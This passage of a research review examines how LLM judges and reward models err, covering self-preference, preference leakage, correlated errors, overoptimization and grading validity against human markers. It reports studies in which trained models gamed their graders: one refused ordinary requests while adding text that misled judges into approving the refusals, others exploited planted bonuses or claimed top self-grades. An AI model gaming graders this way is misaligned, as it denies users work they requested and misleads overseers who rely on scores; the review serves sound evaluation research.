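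*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how people and LLM judges rated the wordiness of 25 models. Across the models, the judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44. People seem to have considered something other than length, such as whether the extra words were needed. The ratings were of wordiness, not quality, so they show only that judges rely on length more than people do.

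### Labels that name the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided differences in writing style by having models choose text instead of writing it. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model had recognizable habits of selection, even though they all chose from the same sentences.

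When the judges weren't told which model had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also gave Kimi's selections high scores. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

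The researchers next told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label. The selection's true source had no significant effect on scores. Most judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

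In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores. A developer can avoid this bias by leaving out the author's name. That is harder when a model reviews and revises its own draft, because the earlier conversation may show who wrote it.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from the judge or from a related model. Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers written by a stronger model, the teacher. If the teacher or a closely related model later judges the student, the student may score well because it has picked up traits the judge favours. Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025).

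In one study, three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's answers, did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B, and then had the teachers judge these student models against one another.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose a student wins 60 percent of its comparisons according to its own teacher and 40 percent according to the other student's teacher. The average of the two is 50 percent, and 60 is 20 percent more than 50. The score for a pair of teachers is the average of this excess across their two students.

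| Pair of teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama may still have been unfair despite their near-zero scores in the last row, because the measure only detects differences between two judges. If both favoured the same style, they could overrate the same student by the same amount, and the score would still be zero.

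Leakage was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. In the experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers and Mistral students, the average leakage score fell from 23.6 to 8.9 percent when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the judges, and to 2.8 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. But an extra generation of training made little difference. When a student of the judge wrote the training data for a new student, the score was still about 19 to 22 percent. A developer might not know of such a link, because most companies don't disclose their training data.

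When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4 percent of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces. To test whether those traces affected the scores, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. Neutralizing the style cut the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and neutralizing the formatting cut it to 9.8 percent. Style and formatting therefore explain a good part of the leakage, but probably not all of it.

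Leakage rose with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Training the student on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, instead of on answers the teacher had written, produced a leakage score of only 5.2 percent. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on subjective ones such as writing tasks.

There is less evidence from real leaderboards. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which the researchers count as student models of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. With only three models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

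Rating agencies had a similar problem when they used their own bond ratings to rate CDOs, but those ratings were at least public, so investors could see where they came from.

### The judge's own answer as the reference

Reference answers can make a judge more accurate, as the last section showed for grading mathematical proofs, but only if the references are right. Developers sometimes have the judge write them. Even without a written reference, a judge deciding whether an answer is correct may in effect compare it with the answer it would have given.

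In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a judge's accuracy. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each of the 1,200 answers wrong if it contained any error. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, they were shown a correct and an incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one.

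The GPT-4o results below use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the experts that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Reference the judge saw | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Using its own answer as a reference helped GPT-4o judge only when that answer was right, and made its judging worse otherwise. Its scores don't show whether its own answer was right, and it had answered only 68 percent of the finance questions correctly. With an expert's answer as the reference, GPT-4o judged well even on questions it couldn't answer itself. A small model with expert references could also judge better than GPT-4o without them.

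The references worked mainly because they were correct, and less because people had written them. In a separate comparison on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 with experts' references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Wrong references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's original references, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues reviewed had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

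The judges also passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, especially when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. This may be self-preference, but consistency could also explain it, since a judge that repeats its original mistake while grading will mark the wrong answer correct. The models in this study date from 2024, and current models would answer more of these questions correctly. But developers now use judges on harder questions too, and a judge's own answer is still a bad reference for any question it gets wrong.

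### When judges agree with a model's self-description

A developer might ask a model to describe its own behavior, then use LLM judges to check the description. Contreras tested whether LLM judges would give the same result as people. Twenty-five models each answered a 300-item questionnaire about habits such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and repeated it 30 times. The answers were consistent and grouped into five traits. Three LLM judges then rated 2,500 samples of the models' actual behavior, and 151 people rated a subset of 300.

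People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the five traits. The models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched people's ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09. But on responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and only 0.18 with people's. Someone who checked the self-descriptions only against the judges' ratings would have concluded that the models described this trait fairly well.

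Differences in length and formatting didn't explain the result. Training may give many models a similar idea of a good assistant, which would then affect both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference appeared on only one of five traits, was barely significant (p = 0.04) before any correction for multiple tests, and came from only 25 models. Contreras calls it suggestive. No judge rated a model from its own developer, so if the effect is real, choosing a judge from another company doesn't remove it.

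### Correlated errors

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

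Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Some of the overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key could lead unrelated models to the same "wrong" answer.

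These shared errors distort scores when a judge's answers serve as the answer key. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right. Another model gets 60 right, 55 of them among the judge's 80 and 5 among the 20 the judge got wrong. Both are wrong on the remaining 15. The judge will mark the 55 as correct, along with every wrong answer the two models share. If they share 5 of those 15 wrong answers, as expected by chance, the model scores 60, which is its true score. If they share 9, it scores 64.

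A model that answered all 100 questions correctly would score only 80, because the judge would mark it wrong on the 20 questions the judge itself got wrong. Kim and colleagues found in real data that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. They needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply rise with accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82 percent of questions. A simple measure divides the agreement above that level by the maximum possible, so an observed agreement of 91 percent would give (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Their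 measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favors and how strongly.

Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative, Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent.

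The bias extended to similar models from other families, so choosing a judge from a different family removes only part of it. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding. Better judges therefore don't necessarily give more independent scores.

### How much a panel of judges helps

A developer who doesn't trust one judge can use three and take the majority verdict. Suppose each judge gives a wrong verdict on 20 percent of answers, and each verdict is simply pass or fail. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

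3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel is therefore wrong 10.4 percent of the time, about half as often as a single judge. If the judges always make the same errors, the panel is wrong 20 percent of the time, as often as a single judge.

Real panels probably fall between these extremes. Suppose three-quarters of the answers are easy to judge and the rest are hard. Each judge misjudges 10 percent of the easy answers and half of the hard ones, and the judges' errors are independent within each group. Each judge is still wrong 20 percent of the time overall, but the majority is now wrong 14.6 percent of the time.

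| How the judges' errors are related | Majority is wrong | A unanimous verdict is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| Linked through hard answers | 14.6% | 5.2% |
| Always the same | 20% | 20% |

The last column shows that agreement between judges can mislead. A developer who assumes the judges are independent would expect a unanimous verdict to be wrong about once in 65 cases, but in the middle row it is wrong about once in 19. Adding more judges wouldn't solve this, because even a very large panel would be wrong about half of the hard answers, or 12.5 percent of all answers. As with defaults among the assets in a CDO, a developer can't work out how often judges fail together just from how often each one fails.

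Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the errors of two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted grade and write no explanation, with those of LLM judges that reason before they answer. All the judges graded the same material, including student essays and chatbot replies, that people had also graded. Seven of the nine datasets used mostly graded scales instead of yes-or-no criteria. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human grades.

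From each of those seven datasets, the researchers took the 12 errors that one decision model, Jev, was most confident about. Three LLM judges had graded the same 84 items, and 242 of their 252 grades (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong grade. The researchers estimated that independent errors would have produced 50.3 percent, which is high because it allows for how often each judge gave the same wrong grade to similar items. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the judges repeated 86.5 percent of its most confident errors, against an expected 47.9 percent. More expensive LLM judges also repeated most of the errors.

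An "error" here is a difference from the human grade, and people often disagreed about these items. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people graded, 62 were on items where those people weren't unanimous. The judges' instructions were also worded differently from the human graders', so the judges may have lacked conventions that the people knew. Some of the shared errors could come from the instructions rather than from anything the models have in common. A panel of models given the same instructions would repeat the shared errors in either case.

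Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the judges' recorded grades into panels. No typical panel was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. A panel could still help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, since it avoids relying on the worst one. But to learn which judge is best, or how often all the judges are wrong at once, the developer needs some correct grades from another source.

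## What happens when a model is trained to raise a grader's score

After thousands of rounds of training on a grader's scores, a model produces more of whatever the grader scores highly. Some of that is good work, and some is work the grader overrates. Training reinforces both, because it uses only the score. If training goes too far, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

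### Why errors don't cancel out

When a bank's model values eight bonds, errors that are as often too high as too low tend to cancel out in the total. But if a grader with similar errors scores eight answers and training favors the one with the highest score, the errors no longer cancel, because an answer is more likely to come first if the grader overrated it. If real quality and the grader's errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winning answer will, on average, score about 2 points above the mean. About 1 point of that will come from better quality and 1 point from the grader's error.

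Banks can have this problem too. A bank that buys whichever bonds its model values furthest above the market price will tend to buy the ones its model overvalues, even if nobody at the bank wants an inflated value.

Selection of this kind wastes effort but doesn't by itself make answers worse. With 1,000 answers instead of eight, the winner would score about 4.6 points above average, and half of that would still be real quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a general version of this result and conclude that something else must cause quality to fall. Their main explanation is that training leads to answers unlike any the grader learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the grader's training data, the grader may learn to reward length. The model being trained will then write longer and longer answers, and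 its score will keep rising after the extra length has stopped helping.

### Where quality peaks

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how far a model can be optimized for a grader's score before the quality of its answers falls. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers for a smaller model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

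They did this with best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the grader picks the one it scores highest, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the model.

To compare different amounts of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new answers have moved from those of the starting model. For each new answer, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, then averages over all the new answers. If a model used to give a certain answer a quarter of the time and now always gives it, the KL divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

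best-of-n selection: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The gain is the rise in the gold score, in standard deviations. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the grader's errors eat into the improvement. Both depend on the grader. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the formula gives these results:

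| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The answer the grader scores highest out of 22,000 is no better than the one it scores highest out of 6. The grader would still score the pick from 22,000 higher, so its scores would not show the lack of improvement.

With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.7. It falls to zero at d = 7.4, and beyond that the model is worse than before training. The formula probably doesn't hold for very small d.

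Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a lower β, so quality peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

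*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits some methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. But a simple quadratic in d fit about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

More preference data allows more optimization, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons the grader learned from. If the gain were proportional to this quantity, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent. In their experiments, this formula fit much better than one based on M or its square root, though for the smallest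 graders it was hard to distinguish from one based on log M. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model, so the result still needs to be tested in actual training.

In all three studies, a model stood in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. Their gold reward model also had the same architecture as the smaller ones. If they shared some mistakes, the gold score would not have shown them, and the real problem would be worse than the measured one.

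### Judges that reason before they score

Current LLM judges often reason at length before they give a score, which might make them harder to fool. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested this in March 2026. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, that learned from it. Some of the smaller judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers used these smaller judges to train three small language models, which the gold judge then scored.

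The results with judges that didn't reason resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most of the trained models eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge used in training, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read 100 answers from one of the trained models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. One user had asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success and got no essay. If the researchers had looked only at the scores, they could have concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem.

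The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this behavior, but it still approved the answers. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers. The trained Llama model scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, compared with 85.2 percent for Gemini 2.5. The other two trained models did less well on the benchmark.

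Ordinary tests of the judges would not have predicted any of this. The table shows how well each judge agrees with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Who gave the trained models high scores in the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Training judge only |
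| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Training judge only |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Training judge only |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Training judge and gold judge |

The last two judges had almost the same agreement but led to very different results. A plausible explanation is that the last one picked up the gold judge's blind spots by learning from its written reasoning. A model that learned to exploit the last judge could then fool the gold judge too. Their errors would be correlated, like those in the previous section.

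A gold judge is therefore more useful for detecting failure than for confirming success. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make the gold judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. A fall is thus fairly good evidence of a problem, though not conclusive, since a gold judge that marks down long answers would also give lower scores if training made good answers longer. A rise is weaker evidence of success, because the model may have learned to raise both judges' scores without improving its answers.

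### Errors that nobody chose

In most training runs, nobody knows in advance what errors a grader will make. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced a known error in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A judge scored each answer normally, but the researchers added a bonus if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. They ran eight experiments with a small model, Qwen3-4B, without telling it about the bonus.

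The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight experiments, taking between 68 and 478 training steps. It tended to learn sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, since training then reinforced the feature along with the good work. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the model to come across it. A grader's error may therefore be harmless with one model or task and serious with another. On a medical benchmark, the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, down from 42.8 before training.

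Something similar happened by accident in ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and other mythical creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal that favored creature metaphors in the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, and later training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the reward signal, but its *Where the goblins came from* says GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

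A bank's managers often have reasons to want a high value, but nobody at OpenAI wanted more goblins. Someone had to think of AIG's $3.6 billion adjustment, calculate it and include it, and an auditor could ask for the reasons. A training run involves no such decision, because the favorable error is spread across many small changes to the model. The developer may have no reason to look for it until someone notices odd answers.

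Controls on people's motives therefore help less with AI training than with bank valuations. A bank can stop paying traders according to values they set themselves, but a developer with an honest team and a carefully chosen grader can still get a model that exploits the grader. People's choices still matter, because a developer who picks the version of a model with the highest training score may well pick one from after the peak in quality.

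### Models that grade themselves

A model can exploit grading errors most easily when it sets its own reward. If its work deserves 0.6 out of 1, an honest grade earns it 0.6, but it can get 1 for work of any quality by claiming 1. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that always claiming the top grade is the best strategy as long as that grade is available and honest work can't reach it. A trader is in a similar position when their bonus depends on a value that they set and nobody else reviews.

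They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one version, the model's reward was the grade it gave its own answer. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward was an outside score. For the summaries, that score was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary.

When Llama was trained to write summaries with its own grade as the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the ROUGE score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside the model. Mistral also graded its arithmetic too highly but got 75 percent of it right, so a model can inflate its grades while still getting most answers right.

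Taking away the incentive by using an outside reward closed the gap between the grades and the outside scores for arithmetic and film reviews, but for summaries the gap fell only from 0.92 to 0.55. Some of the remaining gap may come from ROUGE, which can give a good summary a low score if its wording differs from the reference summary. The experiment also covered only two models, from 2023 and 2024, and three simple tasks.

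The self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. It trains a model on pairs of its own best- and worst-rated answers, so raising every grade by the same amount doesn't change the pairs. But the model can still rate the wrong answers highest.

In another form of self-grading, the model answers the same question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward. Like the self-referential score in the example about Australia's capital, this reinforces the most common answer even when it is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared this method with training on true answers. At first, it did as well or better on three benchmarks. Its performance then collapsed in nearly all settings, after around 1,000 steps even in the most stable ones.

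The damage can extend beyond the training task. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that when a model was rewarded for its own certainty on mathematics problems, the collapse also hurt its performance on programming and general knowledge. A collapse under majority voting had little effect on those other tasks.

However, the grader isn't always the cause of a collapse. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a model trained on programming problems got its reward from a program that checked its code. The share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but shorter runs with other random seeds showed the same pattern. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), constraints meant to keep the model close to its earlier state didn't prevent the collapse. To show that a grader caused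 a collapse, researchers therefore need to compare the model with one trained in the same way on correct rewards, as in the majority-vote study.

### Judges go out of date

A judge can become less accurate when the models it grades change, even if the judge itself stays the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026), using competition mathematics problems. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and a mostly newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50 percent. The judges saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one.

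The researchers trained judges on the older models' answers, using three base models and three training methods. All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the newer models' answers improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Eight of the nine judges trained on newer models' answers did better on those than on older ones. This suggests that newer answers aren't simply harder to judge, even though a strong model's mistakes can be more convincing. How well a judge did depended on whether the answers resembled the ones it had learned from. Performance dropped even more on unfamiliar questions, by up to 10.2 points compared with questions from the judge's training. The newer and older models differed in strength as well as age, so the results can't show how fast a judge goes out of date.

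Training on a grader's scores can cause the same problem within a single run. Each step changes the model's answers, and after enough steps the grader is in effect scoring a new model. Developers can collect new labels and retrain the grader during the run. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, should add β × d × log k to the gain. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, two stages would raise the gain at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to about 2.3. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that each new reward model is as robust as the first.

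A bank's pricing model can also go out of date, as rating models built on years of rising house prices did. But house prices didn't fall because of anything those models had overlooked, whereas AI training moves the answers toward whatever the judge overrates.

### When training on model scores works

Training on a model's scores still often improves the trained model. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model trained without a planted error improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on the medical benchmark. The gain was fairly narrow, since its score on a writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Even in the studies of overoptimization, quality usually rose before it fell.

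The grader's accuracy makes a large difference. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small model on the same rubrics with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Whenever the grader marked a criterion as newly met, the researchers recorded whether three leading models from different companies all disagreed.

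| Grader used in training | New credits that all three models rejected, medical questions | Same, science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the model's apparent progress was false. The grader often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that were on topic but didn't make the required point. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but far fewer.

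The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

A good grader isn't enough if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three checking models compare the medical answers a model gave before and after it was trained with the strong grader. The checking models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The facts that belong in an answer are much easier to list than all the ways it could mislead.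 About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors and other faults.

Training on model scores is therefore most likely to help when the grader is accurate on the kind of answers the model currently produces, the criteria penalize faults as well as reward content, and training stops before scores rise mainly because of the grader's errors. If the model generates its own rewards, its most common answer must also usually be right. Developers may still use a weak grader because a strong one costs more to run.

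The training score alone doesn't show when to stop training. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score was highest at or near the end, even with the weak grader, where the three checking models' scores had peaked earlier. The researchers also tried a signal that needed no other grader. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answer without it. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the checking models' scores. On individual criteria, though not on which answer was better overall, the checking models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

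## How model-given scores compare with outside checks

An outside check can test whether a grader ranks outputs correctly and whether its scores are too high or too low overall. A grader can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a teacher who marks every essay ten points too low still ranks them correctly, while one who gives every essay the class average gets the right average but doesn't separate good essays from bad ones.

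Training mostly requires scores that rank answers correctly, because it favors the better of several answers to the same prompt. Choosing between two models also mostly requires a correct ranking. But a developer deciding whether a model is good enough to release needs the scores themselves to be accurate, just as readers of a bank's accounts need accurate valuations. Merrill Lynch may well have known which of its CDO tranches were better than others, but it valued them at 36 cents on the dollar and sold them for 22.

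### Physics questions with true and false solutions

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark physics work that people had also marked. They compared rankings using the rank correlation between the models' marks and the human marks, which is 1 if both put the work in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They compared levels using the average size of the gap between the two marks. Random errors also widen this gap, so a large gap doesn't always mean that a model marks too high or too low overall.

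The five models marked answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written to 771 questions from physics exams at Durham University. The people who set the questions had marked the same answers, and the models worked without a solution. Another 1,151 questions came from school exams and textbooks. For these, the models saw no solution, the official solution, or a false one with, for example, a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. The table shows the results for the average of the five models' marks and includes essays for comparison.

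| Work | Help given to the models | Average error, as a share of the marks available | Rank correlation with human marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University exam questions | None | 21.6% | 0.70 |
| School and textbook questions | None | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| School and textbook questions | Official solution | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| School and textbook questions | False solution | 31.6% | 0.77 |
| Essays | None | 13.4% | 0.09 |
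| Essays | Marking guidance | 12.9% | −0.04 |
| Essays | Marking guidance and marked examples | 3.2% | 0.03 |

The official solution made the models' scores more accurate and improved their ranking of the answers. With the false solution, the average error was almost four times as large, but the rank correlation fell only from 0.89 to 0.77. The models took marks off correct answers that didn't match the false solution, but generally still scored them above wrong answers.

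A false solution can still harm ranking. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks. Each of the 1,151 questions also had only one answer, so the correlation is calculated across answers to different questions. It doesn't measure how well the models would rank several answers to the same question, which training requires.

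The models also sometimes agreed on a wrong mark. When they had no solution to mark against, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One of these answers put the force on the bottom of a swimming pool at about 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million, because it left out the pressure of the air above the water.

With the official solution, there were only two such cases, but the number of correct answers that all five models scored at zero rose from nine to twelve. A solution helps a judge catch wrong answers, but it can also lead the judge to reject a right answer for its form. One correct answer that the models rejected gave a difference of 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4.

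Even with the official solution, the models had an error of 8.3 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for individual human markers. That comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the reference was the majority vote of three markers, including the one being assessed. But the answers came from older AI models instead of students, and Yeadon and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound on how well AI marking would work in practice.

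### Essays

The last row of the table has the smallest error, but the models' marks show almost no agreement with the human markers' ranking. It comes from 55 scripts of five short essays each, which five experienced markers had graded out of 100. Without help, the models gave an average mark of 52, compared with the human markers' 66, and marking guidance hardly changed this. When the researchers also showed the models 25 essays with their human marks, the models' average rose to 64 and their error fell to 3.2 marks, less than half the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed.

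The examples mostly showed the models which marks to expect, so the error alone doesn't show that the models had become better markers than people. Judging by the spread of the human marks, giving every script 66 without reading it would have produced an average error of only about 2.4 marks, which is lower than the models' error.

The human markers agreed too little on the ranking for this outside check to show much about how well the models ranked the essays. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.05. If their errors were independent, even a perfect marker's ranking would correlate with the average of all five at a little under 0.5. The check was still good enough to show that the models' unaided marks were about 14 points lower than people's.

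A single human marker is an even weaker check. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) used two versions of ChatGPT to mark 50 first-year bioscience essays, each already marked by one academic. Depending on the version and the prompt, ChatGPT's average was between 3.6 marks below and 7.3 marks above the human average of 66, which looked tolerably close overall.

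Individual marks were much further apart. ChatGPT would typically give about 66 to an essay that humans marked at 50, and about 67 to one they marked at 80. Its marks for single essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. The totals also hid larger errors on the seven separate criteria. On subject content, for example, one setup averaged 16 marks more than the academics.

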